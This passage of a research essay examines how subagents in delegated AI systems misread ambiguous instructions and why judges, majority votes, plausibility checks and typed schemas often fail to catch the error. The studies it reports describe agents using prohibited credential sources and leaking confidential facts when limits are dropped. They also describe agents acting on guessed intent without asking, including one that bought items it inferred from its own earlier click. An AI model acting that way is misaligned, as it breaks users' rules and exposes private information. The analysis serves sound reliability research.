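| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
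| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points and compliance by about 5, while unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points and compliance by 73. So when a constraint was unclear, the agents mostly delivered the right output but broke a rule along the way. In the permissions task, an agent could get every permission right and still fail because it had consulted a prohibited source of credentials, and nobody could tell this from the finished permissions. Unclear context lowered completion nearly as much as an unclear goal did. Agents also used the most tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) when context was unclear, on average 66,600 more than the 106,900 of a full run, perhaps because they spent effort finding and comparing possible sources.

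The best available figure for misreading comes from runs with ambiguous constraints. Agents completed the task in 72.3% of those runs but succeeded in only 33.7%, so in 38.6% they did the work and broke a constraint. With the full instructions, the same agents did this in 0.5% of runs. Since they nearly always kept to the constraints when the wording was clear, disobedience and inability can't explain much of the difference. An annotator working only from logs can't make this comparison. However, Huang and colleagues created the temptation themselves by giving the agents tools that could reach protected information. In the ambiguous version of a scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material, but the description of some off-limits tools presented them as resources for the job.

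Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three areas. But an agent could still start some of the tasks that had information missing. A competent stranger would have to stop and ask if a request named a file without saying what to do with it, but could start at once if the request only left out a constraint, and would probably break the same rule as the agent. The agent has then misread the request, although the fault is entirely the writer's. This is why completion was higher with missing constraints than with ambiguous ones, even though no run with missing constraints succeeded.

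For goals, the scores can't separate misreading from other failures. An agent that produced a good summary of the wrong kind scored the same as one that stopped to ask a question or ran past the five-minute limit. The drop from 77.0% to 25.9% with ambiguous goals is therefore better read as a loose upper limit on how much misreading the ambiguity caused.

### How often agents asked

No agent in the experiment received an answer to a question. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent had asked for information or permission and replaced the run's result with the average success rate for the same model, harness and task under full instructions. The estimated success rate is the mean of (1 − C)J + CF, where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and F is the average success rate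 under full instructions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one question brings back all the missing information and that the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start.

Even so, the gains were modest except where the goal was missing altogether. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points with missing goals, 6.6 with ambiguous goals, and just over 3 with either kind of unclear constraint. If the runs with a question would otherwise have failed, and instead succeeded at the 76.5% rate seen with full instructions, then agents asked in roughly 32% of runs with missing goals, 9% with ambiguous goals, and 4% with unclear constraints. Agents asked mainly when they had nothing to go on, and mostly acted on a plausible reading when they had one.

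Whether an agent asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of the runs with a gap in the instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, so a misreading rate for a model alone would mean little. Success with full instructions was also a poor guide to success with unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when something was unclear, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first, at 24.8%, but its results varied between runs. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but all three times only 11.0% of the time. Some of that variation is ordinary unreliability, but it would also be expected if a model settles on different readings in different runs.

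Newer models also tend to go ahead without asking. One task in *EA-Bench* (2026) was to buy camping equipment, and the right number of sleeping pads depended on whether to count a friend's promised supplies. GPT-5.5 decided not to count them and ordered four pads. In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to create a to-do item only if the latest revision of a figure was accepted. The revision was still pending, so the model didn't create the item. Neither model asked the user, and both runs failed. Both models passed the same tasks when they had full information. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

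*PersonaCUABench* (2026) measured how often agents ask clarifying questions. It tested agents that operate a computer for users who word their requests in different ways and often leave requirements unsaid, especially when they want information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) cut task descriptions down to a few keywords and told the agents that they could ask questions. Some agents still picked the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

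### When a model writes the instruction

All of these experiments changed what a user told an agent. The rate could be higher or lower in delegated work. A decomposer usually writes more than a hurried user would, and it can follow a template that covers the purpose, sources and limits of the task. But a leaf lacks the decomposer's context and often can't ask a question before it returns its answer. The experimenters also made sure that every unclear version had a gap that mattered, and nobody knows how many instructions from a real decomposer have one.

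The closest experiment on instructions that models write, by Stojanovska and colleagues, points to instructions that are wrong rather than misread. GPT-5, as orchestrator, added the medium, such as "novel", to as many as 98% of its first requests about older books, and it was right 93% of the time. Such additions make an instruction clearer, but with books too new for GPT-5's training data, the medium was nearly always wrong when it had to delegate. It was right 63% of the time when the same model wrote its own search queries. Contrary evidence didn't always correct the mistake. GPT-5 called *The Calamity Club* a film, and although the executor came across the 2026 novel three times in its search results, it guessed 1913 and GPT-5 accepted the answer.

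If decomposers tend to be too specific rather than too vague, misreadings could be rare even though many of the questions are wrong. This evidence is thin, though, because the newer set had only 100 books, the orchestrator and executor were always the same model, and questions about release years leave little else to misunderstand.

Srivastava and colleagues also examined instructions that a model wrote. They sorted failures to read attachments into three causes: the orchestrator never obtained the name of the field it needed, it had the name but didn't pass it on, or the subagent was told the name and still got it wrong. None of these categories would isolate misreading, because a subagent that misread a name it had been given would fall under the third, implementation error, together with ordinary coding mistakes. That category also included details that arrived only after the subagent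 had written its code, so the published rate of lost details is a lower limit.

Benchmarks for delegation mostly don't measure how often subagents misread their instructions, and neither *MS-Eval* nor *SwarmBench* (2026) reports it. *MS-Eval* checks whether the main agent delegates when it should and whether it picks the same kinds of subagent as human annotators did. A delegation would still score as correct if the right subagent received an ambiguous instruction and did the wrong task. *SwarmBench* uses a model to grade how well the main agent splits up a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and finds that current models are better at assigning work than at combining it.

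Research on what gets lost between agents comes closer. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from playing an unfamiliar game was lost when it wrote a note for its successor. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracks what happens to constraints as agents pass them on. Other researchers have audited logs for handoff errors, including 824 logs for AgentAsk, a method in which agents ask each other questions, but the labels on these logs have the same weakness as those in MAST.

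### What an estimate would need

The rate of misreading per instruction is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the share of instructions that have a second reasonable reading which would change the result, and *b* is how often a leaf that receives such an instruction acts on the wrong reading. There is some evidence about *b* for one kind of gap from the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which agents with an ambiguous constraint finished the work and broke the constraint in 39% of runs. There is no good evidence about *a*, and the rate depends heavily on it.

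As an invented example, suppose *b* is 50% and a plan has 20 subtasks. If 1% of instructions have a second reading that matters, the leaves misread 0.5% of instructions, and the chance of at least one misreading in the plan is about 10%. If 5% of instructions have such a second reading, the chance is about 40%. Both calculations assume that misreadings are independent, which they probably aren't. A decomposer that omits the manager's definition of "active" from one instruction will probably omit it from every instruction that needs it. Fewer plans would then contain a misreading, but those that did would contain several.

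A researcher could measure the rate directly by recording a large sample of instructions from working systems, along with everything the decomposer had in its context. The sample would have to include runs that everyone considered successful, since those are where unnoticed misreadings would be. A leaf would carry out each subtask several times with the instruction alone and several times with the full context, because its answers can vary by chance. People who could see the full context would then judge whether the answers addressed the same task. This method would still miss some cases, such as those in which the decomposer never had a definite reading.

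## Why does an answer to the wrong task look compliant?

Suppose the leaf has counted open accounts and returned 640. The system first checks the format, and 640 passes because the decomposer specified an integer. Some systems also discard answers that show signs of confusion, such as great length, but this answer shows none because the leaf chose one meaning, ran a correct query for it and replied briefly.

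A plausibility check compares the answer with what someone already expects. The company has 1,000 accounts, so a count of 640 looks possible, and $1,281.25 is a believable amount for a customer to spend in a quarter. A narrower range would help if anyone knew one. If 395 customers had bought something in the previous quarter, a jump to 640 should look suspicious. But if the same system produced the previous figure from the same instruction, it probably counted open accounts then too, and the two figures will be similar. Some misreadings would also fall within a narrow range. A leaf that counted buyers from January to March would return 380, only 7% below the correct 410. Comparing the count with the revenue records would be a stronger check, but whoever writes it must have the intended reading in mind.

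### A second model with the same instruction

Many systems have a second model judge whether the answer fits the instruction. If the judge is given only the instruction and the answer, it lacks the same context as the leaf and will probably read the instruction the same way. It may run its own query, get 640 and approve the answer. If the leaf had returned 410, the judge might well have rejected it.

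*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found both effects on multiple-choice questions. The study used the most accurate model from each company or model family as a judge and scored other models by whether their answers matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated more accurate models. They overrated models from their own company or family the most.

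Seeing the answer can also bias a judge towards the leaf's reading of the task. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write formal specifications from a plain-language requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. A wrong program usually failed against the resulting specification. When one passed, it was more often because the model had written the specification to fit the faulty program than because the specification was too weak.

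A judge that has the correct answer does much better, though not perfectly. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a reference answer for each question. The check found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was intended to mean who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model under test replied that the boy and girl characters have no names, which is a good answer to a more obvious reading, and Gemini marked it correct despite the reference answer. Delegated work usually has no reference answer.

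### Why a majority vote helps less than expected

Another safeguard is to run the subtask three times and accept the answer that at least two runs share. If each call errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the wrong answers always match, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. But if all three calls share one misreading in 10% of cases, the vote is wrong in 10% of cases, and a hundred calls would do no better. Real systems probably fall somewhere between. If half of each call's 10% error rate comes from a shared misreading and the other half is independent, a vote of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and no number of extra votes can bring that below 5%.

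The calls can make the same error without influencing one another, because they all start from the same sentence and lack the same remark. Taking a majority vote can make the error more likely, since voting favours the more probable reading even when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the leaf gave the incorrect open-account reading of "active" a probability of 0.7. If a single call picks that reading 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%.

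Software engineers met this problem before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers do this for a missile-interception program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

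Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. A vote removes failures that a majority doesn't share, and this experiment had many of them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems for their precise, unambiguous specifications, so the models shared many failures even without unclear wording. Unclear wording would add another source of shared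 failures.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87% on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

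Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so the two settings can be compared with everything else held constant. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Voting did not become less useful overall, because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. But when several reasoning calls agree on an answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it appears to be.

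These studies mostly concern wrong answers to clear questions, but two others come closer to misreading. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence from each model. Models trained only to predict text often produced several readings in the paper's examples, but after training to follow instructions, most leaned strongly towards one. Rerunning such a model would rarely reveal a second reading. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single ordinary call. When Gemini was wrong, at least two of the runs had usually misread the scene in the same way, for instance by counting one person twice across two shots.

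### Voting at every small step

Some systems rely on votes far more heavily. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER used separate calls for each move and made no mistakes. For each move it kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

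*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.9 and a lead of three votes, the probability of selecting the right answer is 99.9%. The method depends on no wrong answer being more probable than the right one, a condition that Meyerson and colleagues state. For the leaf that gives the intended reading of "active" a probability of 0.3, a lead of three votes would select the right count 7% of the time, and a lead of ten votes 0.02% of the time.

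MAKER also guards against shared errors by discarding replies that are too long or badly formatted, since both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. This check wouldn't have caught the 640, because that reply was short and well formed. Each call in the puzzle also received the full strategy and the exact position of the disks, so there was very little to misread.

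For tasks with more persistent errors, Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt between votes. Different wordings might lead the leaves to different readings, and the disagreement would at least show that something was wrong. But a model that paraphrases "active customers" without seeing the conversation can't add the manager's definition. It may write "customers with open accounts", and every later vote would then correctly follow the wrong definition.

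Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a similar voting scheme on a puzzle with harder moves, in which two rows of checkers swap places. The models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes did not help on those. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious replies would solve this, since a model can be confident and wrong. Their own system has the model work out several future moves, because a bad move may lead to a contradiction. It does this only when the first votes disagree, so it does not catch unanimous mistakes. Looking ahead would also do little to catch the 640, because dividing revenue by it leads to no contradiction.

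The hard moves differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggested combining several. This may work better for puzzle moves than for misreadings, because different models were trained on much the same text and are likely to interpret "active" in the same usual sense.

### What a person sees in the trace

The manager knows what the question meant, so it may read that meaning into the log without noticing. Even the leaf's database query may not reveal a misreading. Suppose the query selects accounts where "status" equals "active", the word the database's designers chose to mark open accounts. The manager sees "active" in both the instruction and the query, and takes the match as confirmation that the leaf followed the instruction.

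A longer trace isn't necessarily more revealing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbot answers were more satisfied with deeper answers that had more references, even when their quality was doubtful. They also took length and formal structure as signs of reliability. A leaf could add a page about removing duplicate accounts and handling missing dates without stating which definition of "active" it used.

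It would help more if the answer briefly stated which reading it had taken. The *Cat in the Hat* answer did, and *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* points out that a real user might have noticed the mismatch and followed up. If the leaf had returned "640 accounts open on 30 September", the manager would probably have seen the mistake at once.

### High marks for an unfinished task

Partial scores can also make a misread task look nearly right. In *AmbiBench*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested phone-operating agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps. They first listed each of the user's requirements separately, such as a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice. They then wrote instructions at four levels of clarity, from detailed steps to ambiguous requests such as "Order a hamburger meal."

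Their *requirement coverage rate* is the average share of a task's requirements that the agent satisfies, and their *task success rate* is the share of tasks in which it satisfies all of them. An agent that orders the right meal and drink but leaves the ice in scores two-thirds on coverage and zero on success. The *key-step hit rate* is the average share of the important steps in a reference solution that the agent also takes, in the same order.

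Two agents that couldn't ask questions, AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, completed none of the ambiguous tasks, although AutoGLM had completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions. Sun and colleagues found that some agents still scored high on coverage and key steps when instructions were unclear, even though they completed no tasks. The researchers attribute these scores to the models' general knowledge, which let the agents guess some of the requirements. A person watching such an agent open the right app, find the menu and add a burger to the basket would see mostly correct behaviour.

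Sun and colleagues also tested Fairy, an agent that can ask questions, with its questions disabled. They reran tasks with incomplete instructions that it had previously completed. Success fell from 100% to zero and coverage fell to 23.8%, so guessing doesn't always earn a high partial score. Success fell that far partly because the tasks were designed so that no agent could succeed by accepting the app's defaults. Wherever an instruction might leave out a detail, the user wanted something other than the default. Real users often want the default, so guessing would work better for them.

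The count of 640 would score well on a measure like this. If the requirements were to count customers, use the calendar quarter, include only those who bought something, and return an integer, the leaf met three of the four. That is 75% coverage, but the manager still gets the wrong figure.

### Acting without a readable task

Sensible-looking actions are weak evidence that an agent has used its instruction. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* replaced the task description with "xxxx" at 400 points partway through simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The agents could still see their earlier steps, and the prompt allowed them to ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses on chores, 36.7% on experiments and 94.6% on shopping. On chores, it acted 99.7% of the time when the earlier steps suggested an obvious next one, and 28.9%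 when they left a choice open.

Some agents treated their own past actions as evidence of what the user wanted. In one shopping task, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey curtains. It noted that the prompt didn't state the user's goal, inferred from its own click that grey must have been a requirement, and bought the curtains. In a log, selecting and then buying grey curtains would look like a consistent plan.

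A leaf usually starts with no history of this kind, so it has less to continue from. But the agents given damaged task descriptions also started from the beginning, and in 82.2% of those runs they asked no questions, although they could have. On chores described only by keywords, such as "kettle shelf" for putting a kettle on a shelf, GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, presumably because the keywords suggested one obvious action. On the science tasks, whose descriptions lacked details such as the sorting rule, its success fell from 84.0% to 52.0%.

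In another experiment, the researchers replaced the task with a complete new one for which the agent's recorded next action was wrong, and kept everything else the same. They tested seven fairly small open models before and during training on recorded agent sessions. Before training, the models repeated the old action at most 10% of the time, so they mostly responded to the new task. By the end, the rate had risen in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. On household chores, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. The results are little evidence of how often the largest models would do this, but they show that training an agent on successful examples can make its actions depend less on its instruction.

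### Tests that can reveal the leaf's reading

All the checks on the 640 examined the answer or the steps behind it. A more direct check is to find out how the leaf interprets the task, most simply by asking it to restate the task before it starts. A restatement such as "I will count the active customers in Q3" is useless because it repeats both ambiguous terms, "active" and "Q3". The decomposer should ask who counts as active and which dates the quarter covers. The decomposer or the manager must then check the reply, because they have the intended reading. A second model with only the instruction would probably accept "accounts open on 30 September".

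A correct restatement doesn't guarantee correct work. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task, but this didn't keep its actions tied to the task. In one case the model was holding a phone and standing by a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer. If a leaf says it will count customers who bought something but its query selects open accounts, the query shows that the leaf counted open accounts.

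Another test is to change one term and see whether the answer changes as it should. Replacing "active customers" with "customers who bought something" should leave the count the same if the leaf has the intended reading. If the count drops from 640 to 410, the leaf had interpreted "active" differently. Changing "Q3" to "Q2" is less informative because the count should change under both calendars. A new number would show that the leaf used the term, but not which months it counted. The test can also miss a misreading if two readings give the same count. If a leaf picks its reading partly at random, its answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit, so the tester needs to run each version several times.

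The last test plants cases on which the readings disagree. A tester could give the leaf a small trial database with seven invented accounts:

| Planted accounts | Bought something, July to September (intended) | Bought something, January to March | Open on 30 September | Open on 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opened in January, still open, never bought anything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 opened in June, bought in August, closed in early September | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
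| 4 opened in January, bought in February, closed in April | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Count the leaf would return | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Each reading gives a different total, so the total shows which reading the leaf used. With one account of each kind, the first three readings would all have given 1. The test can still mislead if the leaf uses a reading nobody planned for. For example, a leaf that took "active" to mean "logged in recently" could return 2 by accident. A leaf that uses the intended reading in the trial may also use a different one on the real data.

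Anyone who knows the readings well enough to plant these accounts could instead write the definition into the instruction. The test is therefore most useful for an instruction that the system will use many times, or when something else, such as a model, suggests the readings. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), a model wrote three interpretations of a question, answered each and took a majority vote. On yes-or-no questions, this often beat a vote among three different models. For a subtask, the separate answers may be more useful than the vote. If a leaf returned 410, 380 and 640, each with its interpretation, the decomposer could pick the right one.

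Models can also write the planted cases, but they may build a misreading into them. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid software tests that models had written. Of these, 28% checked for behaviour that nobody had requested, and 15% reflected a misunderstanding of the plain-language description. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write examples to check formal specifications, and 14 were wrong. Nine of those were for one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues", where GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. Many of their students had made the same assumption, and a leaf that also made it would have passed all nine.

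## What do typed interfaces and output schemas catch?

The leaf that counts customers was told to "return an integer". A programmer who wanted a stricter check could describe the answer in JSON Schema, the standard way to specify structured data:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "active_customers": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1000}
  },
  "required": ["active_customers"],
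  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The answer must have exactly one field, "active_customers", and its value must be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, because the company has 1,000 accounts. A value of 410 passes, while "about 410", 410.5 and 1,200 fail.

A program can check a finished answer against the schema and reject it if it doesn't fit. *Constrained decoding* instead prevents the model from writing an invalid answer. A model writes one token at a time by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes how, before each pick, constrained decoding software works out which tokens could continue the text towards a valid answer and blocks the rest.

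Suppose the leaf has written the field name and gives the next token these invented probabilities: 0.5 for "640", 0.2 for "410", 0.2 for "about" and 0.1 for a quotation mark. The software blocks the last two and scales up the rest, so "640" now has a probability of 0.71 and "410" has 0.29. In the notation of Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, the new probability of token *x* is

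p′(*x*) ∝ p(*x*) × 1[*x* is valid],

where the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. Both numbers are valid, so the odds between them are still 5 to 2 in favour of the wrong one. In longer answers, blocking tokens can shift the odds between complete answers, but the shift has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. The share of answers that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models without constraints, and was 100% for every model with them. On some tasks, constraints fully corrected the answers. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and every value was right once the decoder forced them to write numbers. Another task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever requested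 the search. This answer was valid because the schema required at least one action, and the model's score on the task was the same with and without constraints. A different model requested both actions and got full marks, even though its email read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### What a schema accepts

A schema defines a set of acceptable answers. A misreading passes the schema whenever a competent leaf, working from that misreading, gives an answer in the set. The schema for the customer count accepts any whole number from 0 to 1,000, so 410, 380, 640 and 655 all pass.

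A schema catches a misreading if the wrong task produces a different kind of answer. Suppose a leaf call that should list the customer accounts closed in May lists closed sales instead. If sales have identifiers like D-0193 and accounts have identifiers like A-0193, a schema that requires the letter A will reject the list.

Constrained decoding can remove this benefit. A leaf that is mistakenly listing sales would otherwise write D-0193, but the decoder blocks the D. The leaf might then write A-0193, which identifies an unrelated account, and the list would pass. If the schema were checked only after the leaf had finished, D-0193 would fail and reveal the misreading. Constrained decoding can also hide a leaf's lack of access to the database. The schema doesn't allow "I can't find the accounts table", so the decoder makes the leaf produce a number.

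### Typing the request as well as the answer

So far the types apply only to the leaf's output. They limit what the leaf can return, but they don't tell it which customers to count. Types on the leaf's *input* work differently, because the decomposer has to fill in each field before the leaf starts. The decomposer has the manager's remarks in its context, so it is in a much better position to settle what "Q3" and "active" mean. A typed request might look like this:

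```json
{
  "start_date": "2026-07-01",
  "end_date": "2026-09-30",
  "active_means": "purchased_in_period",
  "count_unit": "account"
}
```

The programmer could add these fields one at a time, and then change the output from a number to a list of account identifiers.

| Addition | Ambiguity it removes | Original counts still possible | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 410, 380, 640, 655 | Everything |
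| Start and end dates | Calendar or fiscal quarter | 410, 640 | Time zone; date of order or of payment |
| Definition of "active" from a fixed list | Purchase or open account | 410 | Whether a refunded order is a purchase |
| Unit of the count | Accounts or companies | 410 | How to treat accounts that merged |
| Account identifiers in the answer | Which accounts the leaf counted | 410 | Whether each account belongs on the list |

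The date type alone rules out very little, since 1 January is as valid a date as 1 July, but it helps by making the decomposer specify one of them. If it chooses January, the leaf will follow that instruction, count the wrong months and return 380. But a manager is much more likely to spot the mistake if the log says "2026-01-01" than if it says "Q3".

A fixed list of definitions helps only if its labels are clearer than the word they replace. If a field accepted "active" or "inactive", the leaf would still have to decide what "active" means. Even "purchased_in_period" needs an explanation of what counts as a purchase. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, every schema field has a name, a type and a plain-language description. A program can check the type, but the leaf still has to interpret the name and description.

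An output field's name can also influence its value, because the model writes the name first and then continues from it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes this point about schemas with identical types but different names. Renaming "active_customers" to "accounts_with_a_purchase" might therefore lead some leaves to the right reading. The name would be working as an instruction, though, and it would come too late for a leaf that had already run its query.

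The customer count needs a unit because one company can hold several accounts. If 350 companies owned the 410 accounts, revenue per company would be $2,342.86, compared with $2,000 per account. The revenue figure needs a unit too. A leaf that reported revenue in thousands would return 820, which is a valid number, and the manager would get an average of $2 per customer.

The list of identifiers doesn't rule out a misreading, since 640 identifiers of open accounts would have the right form. But a person or program can look up the identifiers, which isn't possible with a bare total. The output could also include a field for the definition the leaf used, with the same fixed choices as the request, so a program could compare the two.

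Each of these fields exists because someone foresaw a particular ambiguity, which is realistic for a count that a company runs every quarter. But once the request specifies everything, the company doesn't need a model to interpret it and could run an ordinary database query instead. Fields can specify less of an open-ended task. A date field would have specified which semiconductor shortage Anthropic's subagents should research, but no list of types could define what a good account of its causes should cover.

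### Fewer malformed calls, more misdirected ones

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) directly compared typed inputs with prose. The agent had to diagnose software faults with tools that searched logs, read files and ran tests. One version described the tools in prose, another used JSON Schema, and a third added detailed error messages to the schemas. Sigdel and Baral generated all the descriptions from the same source, so the versions differed in form but not in information.

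They separated calls that broke the tool's input rules from *semantic misuse*, meaning valid calls that did nothing useful for the task.

| Average number per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The rows add up to about 6.9 bad calls per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, so the schemas seem to have changed the kind of mistake more than the number. A call that would have failed because a field was missing could now go through and turn out to be pointless.

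We can learn little from this small pilot about the models that companies use as leaves. It tested one 0.5-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, on eight tasks. The model solved none of them in any version, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help an agent succeed. A capable model would make fewer malformed calls to begin with and might use the valid ones better.

### Passing on limits as well as facts

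A decomposer's typed request can only be as good as the information it received. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied what agents keep when they summarise a conversation for the next agent. They wrote 36 short scenarios that mixed facts needed for a task with limits on how to use sensitive information, such as an instruction to leave a lawyer's appointment out of the final note. Other limits marked a claim as unconfirmed or said that someone had shared it privately.

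Models wrote the handoffs in five formats: free text, free text with a maximum length, free text with an instruction to keep the usage limits, a template with fixed sections, and a typed schema with separate fields for facts, usage limits and context. A judge model scored each usage limit as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). Wang and colleagues also ran the test on 493 recorded agent runs from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. The table gives the average scores.

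| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Free text, short | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Free text, told to keep limits | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template with sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Typed schema | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The typed schema beat free text for DeepSeek and on the PrivacyLens runs, but did worse for the other two models. The untyped template did better than the typed schema in every column, so a labelled place for the limits may matter more than types. The schema was also bulky. GPT-5-mini's typed handoffs were about eight and a half times as long as the scenario conversations they summarised, which averaged only 29 words.

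Severe compression lowered the score for limits far more than any choice of format did. When the models had to write a single sentence of at most 25 words, that score fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while the score for facts stayed at 0.97 or above. Between 25% and 39% of the limits disappeared altogether. Notes about who had shared something privately scored lowest, at 0.29 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek. The study didn't include definitions, but the manager's remark about what counts as active resembles these limits because it qualifies a word in the request, and a summary that omits it still looks complete.

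Wang and colleagues then tested how the next agent handled a typed limit. They attached to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to see it, and told the agent to mention a fact only if its reader was on the list. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked sensitive information in 0 of 48 outputs, and Qwen did so in 4. GPT-5-mini leaked in 43 of 48 with no limits at all, and in 44 of 48 when the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists but kept the typed structure. Misspelling the field's name caused 23 leaks.

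Correct lists did no better than a clear sentence. GPT-5-mini also leaked in 0 of 48 outputs when the handoff stated the limit explicitly in plain language. In a related test, the vague instruction "use discretion" led to 35 leaks, compared with 2 for a statement that the information was confidential. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that typed lists outperform explicit language. They wrote the correct lists themselves, so the absence of leaks with those lists shows what is possible when someone has already extracted the limits correctly. With 5% of the labels wrong, the two main models leaked in 2 and 3 of 48 outputs, and with 30% wrong, in 11 and 15.

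The experiment bears on misreading only indirectly, since an agent that leaks a fact because its limit has disappeared hasn't misread anything. But the effect of wrong values should apply to misreading too. If the decomposer fills in "account_open" instead of "purchased_in_period", every field in the request still has the right type, and the leaf will return 640.

### Interfaces lost in paraphrase

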